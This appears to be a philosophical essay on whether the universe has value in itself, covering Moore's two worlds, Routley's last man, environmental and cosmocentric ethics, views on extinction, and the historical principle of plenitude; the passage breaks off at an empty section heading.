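# Whether the universe has value in itself, and whether all value in it could be lost

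## What it means for the universe to have value, or to lose it

Philosophers and theologians have long disagreed about whether the universe is valuable in itself or only because of the beings that live in it. Space is almost entirely empty, and nobody has yet confirmed life anywhere but on Earth. If everything that matters depends on creatures that can think and feel, and those creatures can die out, then everything that matters could be lost. Some people have held that God or nature would prevent this or make up for the loss. Others think nothing would prevent it, but disagree about how bad it would be.

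Three questions are easy to run together here:

1. Is the universe valuable in itself, or only through some of the things in it?
2. Does anything in nature ensure that value comes about, and that it lasts or returns?
3. How bad would it be if every *value bearer* (anything that has value for its own sake) ceased to exist?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who thinks galaxies have value in themselves can still regard the death of the last mind as the worst thing that could happen to the universe. Someone who thinks only minds matter may worry little about the future, believing that minds arise wherever conditions allow. Someone who thinks minds are rare, fragile and the only things that matter can still hold that their painless disappearance would be no misfortune, because nobody would be left to suffer from it.

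### Kinds of value

*Intrinsic value* is the value a thing has because of its own internal properties. The usual negative example is pain, which is bad because of how it feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) traces this view of pain back to Plato, and describes a test that the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1903. The test is to imagine the thing existing in absolute isolation and ask whether its existence would be good.

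Cash fails that test badly. It has *instrumental value*, meaning that it is worth having for what it gets you.

A collector may treasure a rare stamp without wanting it for any further purpose, so its value doesn't look instrumental. Yet the post office could destroy that value by printing a few hundred million copies, without touching the collector's stamp. If the stamp really is valuable for its own sake, it has *final value*, which, unlike intrinsic value, may depend on a thing's relations to other things. Christine Korsgaard argued for separating final from intrinsic value in 1983, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, defend the separation with further examples, such as a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and a wilderness that no human has touched. They argue that the wilderness would keep its value even if nobody could ever visit it, so it can't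 be valuable merely as a way of coming into contact with untouched nature.

Many philosophers disagree because they think that only states of affairs have value in the end. On their account, the valuable thing is the state *that Diana's dress exists*. That state includes the link to Diana, so its value is intrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this gets the order of explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, they argue, that is because the wilderness is valuable.

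The difference between intrinsic and final value almost disappears for the universe as a whole because, leaving aside gods and other universes, it has nothing outside it to be related to. The difference is real for things inside the universe, since being rare or unique could make something more valuable than its internal properties alone would.

"The universe has value" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the universe contains valuable things, in which case its overall value is roughly the sum of theirs (or, on some views, the average). Or it can mean that the universe as a whole, or its lifeless parts, would have value even if it contained no minds, which is much more disputed.

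### Where value comes from and how far it reaches

Many philosophers dismiss talk of value on a cosmic scale as a confusion. Bernard Williams held that there is no cosmic point of view, and that things matter or fail to matter only from the human one. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Guy Kahane (2013) replies that Williams mixes up the *source* of value with its *scope*. The question of source is whether things are good independently of what anyone thinks, or good because of people's attitudes towards them. Scope is how much of the world one considers when judging value. For Kahane, taking the cosmic standpoint just means considering everything, everywhere, which one can do whatever one believes about the source of value.

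The size of the universe is not evidence about the source of value either. Kahane points out that if modern science rules out objective value, it would do so even in a universe the size of a matchbox. An infinite and silent universe would not abolish objective value if such value exists.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give reasons to think that even if value comes from human attitudes, it need not vanish when the last human dies. They separate what makes something count as valuable (perhaps our preferences) from the features it is valuable for, and compare this with chess. A move is legal because of the arrangement of the pieces, but the arrangement only has that effect because people have adopted certain rules. Similarly, pain might be bad because of the way it feels, but the feeling might only have that effect because of people's attitudes. People can also have preferences about situations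 in which nobody has those preferences. Kahane gives the example of a prehistoric mammal dying in agony, which hardly anyone would call neutral just because humans had not yet evolved to disapprove of it.

Someone who thinks value depends on attitudes can still ask how good or bad a universe without humans would be. The exception is a cruder subjectivism, on which a thing has value only while some creature is valuing it. On that view, value by definition ends with the last valuer, and after that there is no fact about whether its loss is bad.

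### Size, value and significance

Kahane argues that the size of the universe doesn't make human life matter any less, though people commonly feel that it does. If something has value because of its internal properties, nothing outside it can change that value, including the amount of space around it. A given pain is just as bad in a giant as in a Lilliputian, and just as bad at the centre of the universe as in a corner of it. So if people and their experiences have intrinsic value, they don't lose any of it by being small, badly located or due for extinction.

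The argument has an obvious gap, because final value of the kind a rare stamp has *can* depend on surroundings. Kahane admits this, but answers that the central cases, such as the badness of pain and the moral importance of persons, are intrinsic. For the other cases, Kahane cannot see why an object in a vast hall should be worth less than the same object in a cabinet. This second answer is more an appeal to common sense than a proof. But anyone who rejects it needs to explain how empty space reduces the value of things, and the most familiar way for surroundings to affect value is through rarity, which would increase it.

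Kahane argues that the feeling persists because people confuse value with *significance*. To be significant, a thing must have or bring about enough value to deserve attention, given what else is in view. A stain on your suit doesn't deserve much attention while you are watching a terrible accident, though it is as bad as it was before. *Cosmic significance* is how much attention a thing deserves when we take into account everything of value in the universe. Since local tragedies get little attention in national histories, it is natural to expect that all of human history would deserve none on the cosmic scale.

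But how much significance a thing loses depends on how much else of value exists, and empty space adds none. Whether other minds exist therefore matters far more than the size of the universe.

Kahane tightens the definition in a later paper, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*. A thing's importance within a domain, on this account, depends on how much difference it makes to the domain's total value compared with the other things in it. Ben Jonson would therefore have been a more important figure in English literature if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's work and its influence had been exactly the same.

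In *Do we matter in the cosmos?* (2017), the philosopher Nick Hughes thinks this misdescribes what troubles people. The famous laments about human insignificance mention how small and brief human life is, but never the possibility of crowds of aliens. Hughes reports feeling just as unimportant, if not more so, when imagining a barren universe as when imagining one full of life. Hughes suggests that the feeling really comes from a lack of causal power, because almost everything in the universe will carry on as before, whatever humans do.

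Kahane replies by imagining a machine that lets humans rearrange the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. The machine would vastly extend human causal reach, but that added reach would be worth nothing, because it makes no difference where those planets go. Kahane adds that a part can change the value of a whole without causing anything elsewhere in it. A few weeks of agony at the end of a pleasant life make it a worse life, even though they don't change the earlier years. In the same way, a tiny part of the universe could determine how good the whole universe is.

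Hughes may well be right about the psychology of at least some people. But this doesn't much matter for the question of what would be lost if humanity disappeared, because Hughes agrees that power is only worth having as a means to other things.

The philosopher David Benatar objects that having the *most* value is not the same as having *much* value. Kahane accepts this point about value but denies that it applies to significance, which he says is always comparative. His definition has the slightly odd result that a single slug in an otherwise lifeless universe would be as cosmically significant as anything can be. Its death would end all value in that universe, even though only one slug had died. To judge how terrible a loss of all value is, we therefore need to know how much value there was, as well as the share that was lost.

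### Whether nature lines up with what is good

The universe isn't the sort of thing that could care, so calling it indifferent is not much of a complaint if taken literally. In *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, Kahane argues that people who complain of this are really objecting to a mismatch between what happens and what is good. Kahane calls the degree of match *value correspondence*. It can be total, as in a world that a perfect God arranges for the best, or very slight. Some physicists and theologians point out that life could arise only if several physical constants fell within extremely narrow ranges, and infer that something set them for that purpose. Even if they are right, this directly establishes only that value bearers can appear somewhere, at some time, and those value bearers might still suffer badly and soon vanish.

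How good things tend to be is one matter, and *why* they tend to be that way is another. Kahane distinguishes three possibilities:

- **Grounded correspondence:** good things happen because they are good. A benevolent God would produce this, but so would an impersonal law of karma, or the Platonist principle that goodness itself drives the world. No mind need be involved.
- **Dispositional correspondence:** blind causes happen to tend towards the good. Natural selection is Kahane's main example. Over time it has produced more kinds of living things, then consciousness and pleasure, then knowledge and love. A biologist can explain all of this without once mentioning that any of it is good. The same process also runs on starvation, disease and predation.
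- **De facto correspondence:** things turn out well by luck. If there are enough universes, a few of them will probably be utopias by pure chance.

Kahane illustrates the role of luck with a child who repeatedly escapes harm by coincidence. Anyone who loved the child would be relieved, and would also wish that the child's safety had never depended on luck.

A whole civilisation could be in the child's position. Suppose it contains the only thinking beings in the universe, ten large asteroids have already missed their planet, and an eleventh is on its way. If the ten misses were luck, they give no grounds for expecting another. If they had a blind cause, what to expect next depends on what that cause was. A giant neighbouring planet whose gravity deflects most asteroids may well deflect the next, but it gives no protection against a plague or a dying sun. There is reason to expect help against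 whatever comes next only if the asteroids missed *because* it was good for them to miss, and even then the helping force might be too weak. John Stuart Mill, for example, took seriously the idea of a God who was supremely good but limited in power.

A force that protected value might not protect human beings, because it could preserve value in some other form. Kahane thinks that a world shaped by goodness would almost certainly never have contained us, since we are the product of millions of years of bloodshed and not obviously the best of all possible creatures.

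Kahane suspects that most people care more about how much good there actually is than about the arrangements that produce it. That seems right for judging the past. But when we ask whether value will last, the arrangements are almost all that matters, because a run of good fortune looks the same to those living through it whichever of the three arrangements produced it.

### Ways of losing value

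"Losing all value" could mean that something destroys everything that now has value. It could also mean that nothing new with value ever comes into being, which might happen without anyone dying early. More strangely, it could mean that the value of the past is somehow undone.

Kahane rejects the last idea outright. He holds that a later extinction cannot affect the intrinsic value people have already realised. The philosopher Günther Anders, by contrast, wrote that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, after which it would be as if they had never existed. Whether extinction could undo the past in this way is a separate dispute.

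A person can also object to destroying something without objecting to preventing it from existing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that one can think Diana's dress ought to be preserved without thinking that the world is better for containing it. Similarly, a person might think it monstrous to wipe out humanity yet see no reason to bring more humans into existence.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) applies a general framework for the ethics of extinction to artificial superintelligence. The framework begins by separating *Going Extinct*, the process, from *Being Extinct*, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad insofar as it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Much of the modern debate is about whether Being Extinct would add to that badness.

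On the *equivalence view*, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On the *further-loss view*, it is bad beyond the harm done to those who die in it. On the *pro-extinction view*, it would be better if humanity, or all sentient life, no longer existed. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, illustrates the difference with a graph of how bad a catastrophe is as it kills more people. The line rises steadily until the last person dies, then levels off on the equivalence view, jumps on the further-loss view, and falls on the pro-extinction view.

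The clearest test of these views is extinction without a catastrophe. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the species dies out over about 120 years. An equivalence theorist sees nothing bad in this, while a further-loss theorist may see a colossal tragedy. A pro-extinctionist sees an improvement, brought about in more or less the only acceptable way, since almost nobody in that camp favours killing people to cause extinction.

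If *Homo sapiens* died out and whales did not, there would still be value bearers on Earth. Some writers also use "humanity" to include any descendants humans may have, even non-biological ones, so our species could disappear without "human extinction" in their sense. Two people who say they want to prevent extinction may therefore want different things.

People who hold these positions often disagree about how to count people who do not exist yet. On the *total view*, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. The total view makes an empty future a vast loss if future lives would be good on balance, but it supports the pro-extinctionist if they would be miserable on balance. A person-affecting view usually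 leads to equivalence, because there is nobody for whom the empty future is worse. Someone can reject the total view and still believe in a further loss, for instance because extinction would leave the work of science unfinished, or because paintings that are valuable for their own sake would rot with nobody to look after them.

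## Whether a universe without minds has value

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that of all the things people commonly call good, none seems good on reflection except in relation to some consciousness. On this view, the end of all minds would be the end of all value, including any value in paintings, mountains and galaxies. Beauty looks like the hardest case for the view, since an artist may spend a lifetime making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them. But Sidgwick wrote that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. He added that when people call beauty objective, they usually mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds.

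### Moore's two worlds

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, which is "one heap of filth". He stipulates that no human being has ever seen or ever could see either world. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that anyone able to produce one or the other would have a reason to choose the beautiful one.

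Moore needed the example to show only that beauty makes *some* difference when nobody can benefit from it, since that would make Sidgwick's principle false. He agreed that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it, that nobody will ever face such a choice, and that in real life there is always something more important to aim at than unseen beauty.

Even someone who shares Moore's preference might doubt that the beautiful world is good, because it could be worth nothing and the filthy world less than nothing. To find out, we would have to compare the beautiful world with no world at all, using Moore's test of imagining a thing in isolation. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the book, he explains that the test rules out things that seem good in themselves only because we can't do without them. Moore put freedom among these things because he thought it valuable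 only for what it makes possible.

One problem is that the reader has to picture the two worlds, even though Moore stipulates that no one can see them. Moore even describes the ugly one as full of whatever is most disgusting "to us". A reader may therefore prefer the beautiful world because of what it would be like to look at, while sincerely believing that they have left the viewer out. It is hard to see how readers could tell by introspection whether they have made this mistake.

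People also get different results from the method. In a passage that Kahane quotes, W. D. Ross invited readers to contemplate any universe without minds, and was confident that they would find nothing in it to call good in itself. This is more or less Moore's experiment with the opposite outcome. In *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (1983), the philosopher Thomas Hill considers a tree thriving alone in a universe with no sentient beings. He expects nature lovers and people inclined to cut down forests to disagree about its value, and concludes that intuition is a poor way to settle the question.

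Moore's own answer also changed. In *The Ideal* he had already conceded that unseen beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of beauty. In his 1912 book *Ethics* he wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness. He also thought that nothing could be intrinsically bad without feeling, which would make the heap of filth neutral. Roger Lamb's *The Last Man* (2018) documents that by 1942 Moore held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience, a view close to Sidgwick's.

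This retreat is easy to confuse with another that Moore made in the same year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he conceded that moral judgements might express feelings instead of reporting facts, but soon took the concession back. As far as anyone has shown, he never reversed his retreat about beauty. The two issues are independent, since one can believe both that goodness is objective and that only experiences have it.

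### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the surname Sylvan, presented a case that involves an action rather than just a comparison of worlds. The last man, who has survived the collapse of the world system, sets about painlessly killing every animal and plant he can.

Routley used this example against the principle that people may do as they wish so long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. He thought this principle was at the core of Western ethics, and called it "basic (human) chauvinism". The last man obeys it, yet Routley thought the man's actions were plainly wrong. If so, the principle is false, and we need a new ethic without it.

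Lamb points out that this establishes little about the new ethic. Routley's 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value, and the example doesn't show why the last man acts wrongly. It does make it very difficult to explain the wrong by the forests' value to people, since nobody will be left to use or enjoy them. Lamb suggests that the destruction could even begin after the man's own death, so that he has no use for them either.

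Routley also described a large population of last people who know that radiation has left them unable to have children. They humanely exterminate all the wild animals, farm every bit of arable land and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They may do this to meet reasonable needs or to keep from brooding on their extinction, but Routley thought they still behave badly. Lamb finds this case more informative than the last man case because it sets whatever value nature has in itself against real benefits to people.

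J. Baird Callicott, one of the founders of environmental ethics, wrote in 1979 that he could not find a major European ethical system that passed Routley's test. Robert Elliot thought that *preference utilitarianism* did. On this view, outcomes are good insofar as they satisfy people's preferences, whether or not those people ever find out. If Routley wants stands of mountain ash to be growing in 2078, there is some reason not to cut them down, even if everyone is dead by then.

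That protects the forest only if enough people care about it. Routley had already objected to leaving such matters to luck, writing that the blue whale's survival should not depend on what people have seen on television.

Other critics doubted the intuition itself. Don Mannison asked what anyone could say to a person who didn't share it, and said that a world without valuers is a world without values. Roman Altshuler, in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, reports that many of his students see nothing wrong in most of the cases. He adds that it would also seem objectionable for the last man to deface Picasso's *Guernica*. If the two intuitions are of the same kind, then either paintings have moral standing or forests have no more of it than paintings do, and environmentalists were not hoping to prove either conclusion. Lynch and Wells (1998), in *Non-Anthropocentrism*, roughly accept the second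 conclusion and argue that any value non-human things may have is aesthetic, not moral.

The *Guernica* comparison is a weaker objection to the claim that value can outlast minds. If forests and paintings had aesthetic value with nobody there to see them, a mindless universe would still contain something of value, whatever we called that value.

A bigger limitation is that the last man kills animals, many of which can feel. Even a painless death deprives them of whatever pleasures they would have had. Someone who believes that only minds matter can therefore easily condemn him, as long as they count animal minds. To test whether anything matters without minds, we have to take the animals out of the story. If we also want to test whether anything matters without life, we have to take out the plants and microbes too, and imagine the last man dynamiting cliffs on a dead planet. It is much less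 obvious that this would be wrong.

### Value in nature or a fault in the man

Hill responds to the problem by considering the character of the person who destroys nature instead of the value of what is destroyed. His 1983 paper begins with a wealthy eccentric who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree, cut it all down and covered the yard with asphalt. We may struggle to name a right that this violated, but we can still ask, "What sort of person would do a thing like that?"

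Hill compares this to a grandson who pretended to be devoted to his grandmother to get an inheritance, and who secretly spits on her grave. The spitting may harm nobody, but it disturbs us because of what it reveals about him. Similarly, someone indifferent to nature may lack humility, gratitude, or any feeling for beauty. Hill thinks such indifference is often a sign that a person lacks the traits from which certain virtues normally grow, though he does not call it a vice in every case.

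This explains much of the reaction to the last man, especially if we imagine him as vindictive. In Callicott's retelling, the last people act out of bitterness, but Lamb objects that Routley deliberately gave them good reasons. People who quarry a mountain to keep their spirits up aren't malicious, so a reader who still condemns them must be objecting to something other than malice, though it might be the kind of insensitivity that Hill describes.

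But if nature weren't worth being sensitive to, it is hard to see why insensitivity to it would be a fault. Being unmoved by gravel, for example, isn't considered one. Holmes Rolston, probably the best-known defender of value in nature, makes a similar point. Altshuler reports him as holding that we should begin with the value of natural things rather than the benefits that virtue brings to the virtuous. Altshuler thinks this criticism is slightly off, because a virtuous person on Aristotle's account already values such things for their own sake. But he has other doubts about the character approach. Gratitude normally depends on what the giver intended, and nature intends nothing. It is also hard to show that someone who has always lived in a city would have a better life by caring about distant forests.

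Hill later conceded part of this point. In *Finding Value in Nature*, Hill (2006) argues that readiness to appreciate what is good is itself a virtue, and accepts that whether this virtue requires us to value nature depends on whether nature is valuable. He thinks that parts of it are. On his account, to call a canyon valuable in itself is partly to say that its features make it worth valuing for its own sake, and perhaps to expect that informed and reasonable people would tend to agree. He denies that this commits anyone to a mysterious property of goodness in the rocks. The character approach therefore allows for value in nature, on a modest account of what value is.

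We can separate the two explanations by removing the man. Suppose that an hour after the last person dies of natural causes, an asteroid kills all remaining life on Earth. Nobody is left whose character we could criticise. If the destruction still seems bad, the badness must lie in what is lost.

Hill writes that if human beings disappeared tomorrow, many of us would count it as a further misfortune if the Earth became a lifeless, smouldering rock. He adds that this is no doubt largely, and for some people entirely, because of concern for animals. That seems right, and it suggests that the last man thought experiment is better evidence for the value of animals than for the value of anything mindless. Some people are also concerned about forests as such, but almost none of their concern seems to be for the rock itself, which would still exist.

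### Valuing life and valuing the cosmos

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, the field began in the early 1970s, when philosophers challenged the moral superiority of humans over other species and looked for rational arguments that nature has intrinsic value. Some philosophers in the field think this is unnecessary because human interests give us enough reason to protect the environment. Those who want to go beyond human interests disagree about which nonhuman things have intrinsic value.

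*Biocentrism* is the view that every living thing has value, including those that feel nothing. *Ecocentrism* is the view that wholes such as species and ecosystems have value. Its classic statement is the "land ethic" of the American forester Aldo Leopold, who wrote in 1949 that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of life. If a forest has too many deer, an ecocentrist can readily approve of shooting some of them, while someone who values each deer individually would find this harder to justify.

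There is a quick argument against going beyond human interests at all. Richard and Val Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), set out its steps:

1. Values depend on the preferences of valuers.
2. Valuers' preferences depend on their interests.
3. Valuers are human.
4. Therefore, values depend on human interests.

The Routleys accept that the conclusion follows but say that not all the premises are true. Claim 3 is doubtful because intelligent aliens could be valuers and some humans, such as newborn babies, perhaps aren't. Claim 2 looks even more doubtful, because people do have preferences that don't benefit them, such as wanting trees to be standing long after everyone is dead.

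The Routleys also object to moving the boundary from humans to all sentient creatures, though they admit that this is less arbitrary. They are right that being able to do logic is no better a reason for moral consideration than being able to mix concrete. But their opponents can reasonably reply that sentience is different, because a creature that can feel has a point of view from which things go well or badly, and a cliff doesn't.

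Rolston doesn't think value requires a point of view. As Altshuler summarises him, he finds it implausible that humans generate the value they find in nature, because they only recognise it. He extended this view beyond living things in a 1986 essay on preserving natural value in the solar system. He argued that nature is a creative process that produces places and objects with an integrity of their own, and that a natural place that deserves a proper name deserves respect.

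Rolston is surely right that people experience themselves as discovering the grandeur of a canyon, but this is weak evidence that the grandeur would exist without them. We also seem to discover that sugar is delicious, and sugar would not be delicious in a universe with no one to taste it. Altshuler raises a separate difficulty, which is that even if natural things have value independently of us, this doesn't yet explain what we owe them. If a plague bacterium has such value, for example, it is still unclear what we owe it.

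*Cosmocentric ethics* holds that the universe, including its non-living parts, has moral value. In 1997, Mark Lupisella and John Logsdon asked whether space exploration calls for such an ethic, partly to consider what humans would owe to any microbes they found on Mars. They described it as an ethic that puts the universe first and appeals to some characteristic of the universe to justify value and, ideally, to measure it.

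It is hard to choose which characteristic gives the universe value. A moon that someone has blown to pieces exists just as much as an intact one, so an ethic based on existence alone would give no reason not to blow up moons. Complexity or creativity would give better guidance. But living things, and brains above all, are among the most complex objects anyone has found, so a cosmocentrist who measures value by complexity could end up with priorities quite like those of someone who cares mainly about life and minds.

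A person can also revere life without thinking that the rest of the universe is worth anything. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2025), for example, centres his view on the value of life rather than the value of the cosmos as such, so his position isn't cosmocentric, even though it draws on astronomy. If living worlds are precious partly because so much of the universe is barren, then the barrenness matters as a contrast, but that reasoning doesn't make barren planets valuable in themselves.

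### A trillion canyons

Kahane argues that if the Grand Canyon is valuable for its own sake, then so are the Valles Marineris on Mars and probably trillions of canyons and mountains on unnamed planets. It would then be hard to exclude supernovas, black holes or even the darkness between galaxies. Each of these might have only negligible value, but their combined value could far exceed that of everything on Earth.

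Kahane puts no figures on their value, so here are some purely for illustration. Suppose all life on Earth is worth as much as 10 billion human lives, which covers everyone alive today and leaves a modest allowance for animals and plants. A trillion lifeless canyons outweigh the lot if each is worth more than a hundredth of a human life:

10 billion lives ÷ 1 trillion canyons = 0.01 lives per canyon

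One might reasonably doubt that a canyon nobody will ever see is worth a hundredth of a human life, which is nearly ten months if a life lasts eighty years. But a trillion is a small number by astronomical standards. Kahane cites an estimate of about 300 sextillion stars (3 × 10²³) in the observable universe. If there is one canyon per star, and each is worth one second of human life, the canyons are worth roughly 120 trillion lives of about 2.5 billion seconds each. That is 12,000 times as much as all life on Earth, so if everything on Earth died, the value of the universe would fall by less than a hundredth of one per cent.

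If a canyon has any value above zero, however small, and values simply add up, then enough canyons will outweigh any finite number of lives. Assigning each canyon a lower value only increases the number of canyons needed.

Kahane thinks this result is absurd. If God had to choose between a barren universe full of magnificent chasms and one with dull landscapes and sentient life, He should clearly create the one with sentient life. It would also be very odd to answer the problem of evil by saying that the beauty of distant planets easily outweighs all the suffering on this one. A determined cosmocentrist could accept these consequences, but the case for giving canyons any value rested on intuition, and the intuition that suffering matters more than canyons is much stronger.

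Perhaps the mistake is adding the values together. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore warns against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. The trillionth canyon might add almost nothing to a universe that already has plenty. This rules out simple addition, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer, since on Moore's principle a whole can also be worth far more than the sum of its parts. We would also need to explain why the value of lives should keep adding up when the value of canyons doesn't. The obvious explanation is that every life matters to the one who lives it, but accepting this goes a long way towards the view that only minds matter.

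Kahane offers two ways to avoid the absurdity and doesn't choose between them, because his argument for human significance works on either.

**Canyons have value only as objects of contemplation.** On this view, unseen canyons add nothing to the total, however many there are. It also implies, contrary to Moore's original judgment, that the beautiful world nobody can see is no better than the heap of filth. It is unclear, too, what counts as contemplation. If a canyon has value only while someone is looking at it or thinking about it, a probe that photographs a new one on Mars creates value there instead of finding it. If it is enough that someone *could* contemplate it, a great many unseen canyons have value after all, and that value may again add up. The safest version places the value in the experience of seeing the canyon and treats the canyon only as a means to that experience, but many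 people who admire canyons will feel that this leaves out the value they see in the canyon itself.

**On one view, canyons have value of their own, but no amount of it can outweigh the value of minds.** Philosophers call this ranking *lexical* because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. The view keeps Moore's verdict about the two worlds and still puts sentient life first. But if the ranking covers all sentience, one moment of faint pleasure in a snail is worth more than the beauty of every galaxy. If it covers only more complex minds, some small difference between two animals must separate one whose value canyons can outweigh from one whose value they never can.

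Under this ranking, the beauty of nature also has almost no bearing on what anyone should do. Nearly every real decision has at least a tiny chance of affecting some mind, and on a strict lexical view even that chance takes priority over any amount of natural beauty. Moore accepted something similar when he wrote that the pursuit of beauty for its own sake must always wait while a greater good is attainable.

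Some people think that an orderly universe is better than a chaotic one, whatever it contains. Kahane doesn't deny this, but he doubts that an observer of the whole universe should concentrate on the laws of nature and treat sentient life as an afterthought. He suggests that the laws are valuable partly because they make life possible.

### What would be left after the last mind

If Sidgwick, Ross and the later Moore are right, nothing of value would remain once all minds had gone. Sunsets would still happen, but it would not be good that they did. For the same reason, nothing bad would remain either. The view that canyons are valuable only when someone contemplates them has the same implication, at least if no new minds ever appear.

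Biocentrists think all value on Earth would end only with the last living cell, and forests and bacteria could survive the last animal by hundreds of millions of years. An ecocentrist might even expect the world to improve for a while after human extinction, as ecosystems recovered from the damage people had done. The loss of all other animals, however, would harm the many ecosystems that depend on them.

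Someone who simply adds up the value of everything in the cosmos would conclude that almost nothing had been lost. Of these positions, only this one allows that the end of all minds everywhere could be a minor event, and the canyon argument counts against it more than against the others.

On the lexical view, a beautiful universe without minds would still have some value, but no amount of beauty could make up for the loss of even one mind. In practice, this is very close to saying that no value would be left. The difference would matter to somebody in the last man's position, on a dead planet with dynamite and certain that no other mind would ever exist. The lexical view gives him a reason not to blow up the cliffs even if he doesn't want to look at them, which he would not have if Sidgwick was right.

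## The older belief that nature always restores value

Asking what would be left after the last mind assumes that minds could disappear forever. In a 2019 essay for The Conversation, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan argues that hardly anyone in Europe assumed this before about 1700. People expected plagues, floods and the Day of Judgement, but they also thought that the universe was as full of value as it could be. So they believed that other planets had people too, and that whatever perished on this one would eventually return.

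### The principle of plenitude

The historian Arthur Lovejoy named the central idea in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). The *principle of plenitude* is the doctrine that every real possibility sooner or later comes about. In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, a podcast interview, Moynihan distinguishes three versions of it:

1. Whatever can happen will happen.
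2. Whatever can happen will happen reliably, again and again.
3. Everything that can happen is happening right now, and always will be.

The first version does not guarantee that anything lost will return. Humans have already existed, so the principle would still be true if they all died tomorrow and never came back. The second version does guarantee a return, though perhaps after an immensely long gap. The third version allows no gap. Not everything possible is happening on Earth at this moment, so believers in the third version need other worlds where the rest is happening.

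Aristotle argued that species last forever. As a guest on 80,000 Hours reconstructs the argument, the world has always existed, so if a species could vanish and never return, this would already have happened. Species still exist, so they can never vanish for good. The argument relies on an unusual idea of possibility, in which "possible" just means "sometimes happens". "Sometimes" covers the future as well as the past, so anything happening now will happen again.

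The argument depends on an infinite past. The permanent disappearance of humanity also seems possible, and if everything possible happens, it should happen too. Aristotle can answer that if it were possible, it would have happened long ago. Someone who thinks the world had a beginning can't give this answer, and for them the principle that everything possible happens supports permanent loss as much as it supports return.

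None of the three versions mentions value. Descartes, for example, wrote that the laws of nature make matter take on every form it can, one after another. If matter does this repeatedly, love and geometry will come back, but so will smallpox, and none of them will come back because it is good or bad.

### Why an empty world seemed unjust

Christian writers usually added a claim about value, which was that the world contains as many valuable things as it can. A good and all-powerful Creator would hardly leave whole planets standing empty. Put together, the two beliefs give an argument that no loss of value can be permanent:

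1. Creatures with minds are possible, as the Earth shows.
2. Leaving a world empty for ever would be a waste or an injustice, and nature (or God) permits neither.
3. So other worlds have minds of their own, and a world that loses its minds will gain new ones.
4. So a catastrophe can remove value from one place for a while, but never from the universe for good.

On this reasoning, the end of the Earth would be a local misfortune. The Conversation essay quotes the astronomer Thomas Wright, who wrote in 1750 that the destruction of our planet might matter as little as "Birth-Days or Mortalities" do on Earth. The 80,000 Hours interview gives two more examples. Alexander Pope thought that everything happens for a good end, including the destruction of the Earth, and that it is a mercy not to know the date. Around 1800, the theologian William Paley defended mice and mosquitoes by arguing that they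 fill places where no humans live, so the amount of value in the world never falls below a certain level.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, and some of the best-known thinkers credited with that step believed something weaker. In an essay for The Conversation, Moynihan writes that Galileo declared in the 1660s that an uninhabited world is "naturally impossible" because it would be "morally unjustifiable". Galileo died in 1642, and the date may come from Thomas Salusbury's English translation of his work, published in 1661.

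In Galileo Galilei's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), the characters discuss the matter more cautiously. Sagredo, an intelligent layman, says that an Earth on which nothing ever grew or changed would have been a useless lump, as would the Moon or Jupiter. Simplicio, who defends Aristotle, replies that growth and change on the Moon would be pointless unless they benefited people living there, an idea he considers fabulous or impious. Sagredo answers that he neither knows nor believes that the Moon has plants or animals like ours, still less people. Salviati, who usually speaks for Galileo, thinks that anything the Moon does produce must be utterly unlike what we know, because the riches of nature and the power of God require it.

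This argument from plenitude implies that worlds vary, not that they contain copies of us. If every world holds something different, losing one means losing something that exists nowhere else.

In his *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz wrote that there is nothing "fallow, sterile, or dead in the universe." He meant mainly that every bit of matter is full of living things, like a pond full of fish. A planet could therefore lose all its people without being dead in his sense, which may not be much comfort to someone who cares about minds.

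The essay also attributes to the astronomer Edmond Halley a 1753 argument that it would be "unjust" to leave the inside of the Earth "unoccupied". Halley died in 1742, and his *An Account of the Cause of the Change of the Variation* gives the current year as 1692. In it, he was trying to explain why compass needles slowly change direction, and he proposed that the Earth is a hollow shell with smaller globes turning inside it. He expected critics to ask what use such globes were in the dark, so he suggested that they might have their own sources of light, and that God had arranged the Earth's matter to give living creatures as much surface as possible. He pointed out that people in crowded cities build several storeys for the same reason.

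Halley's argument is about usefulness more than justice. He admitted that he had made the globes habitable "designedly", for readers fond of arguments from purpose. He may not have been very fond of them himself, but he clearly expected his readers to be, which is decent evidence that the belief was widespread.

### Destruction followed by return

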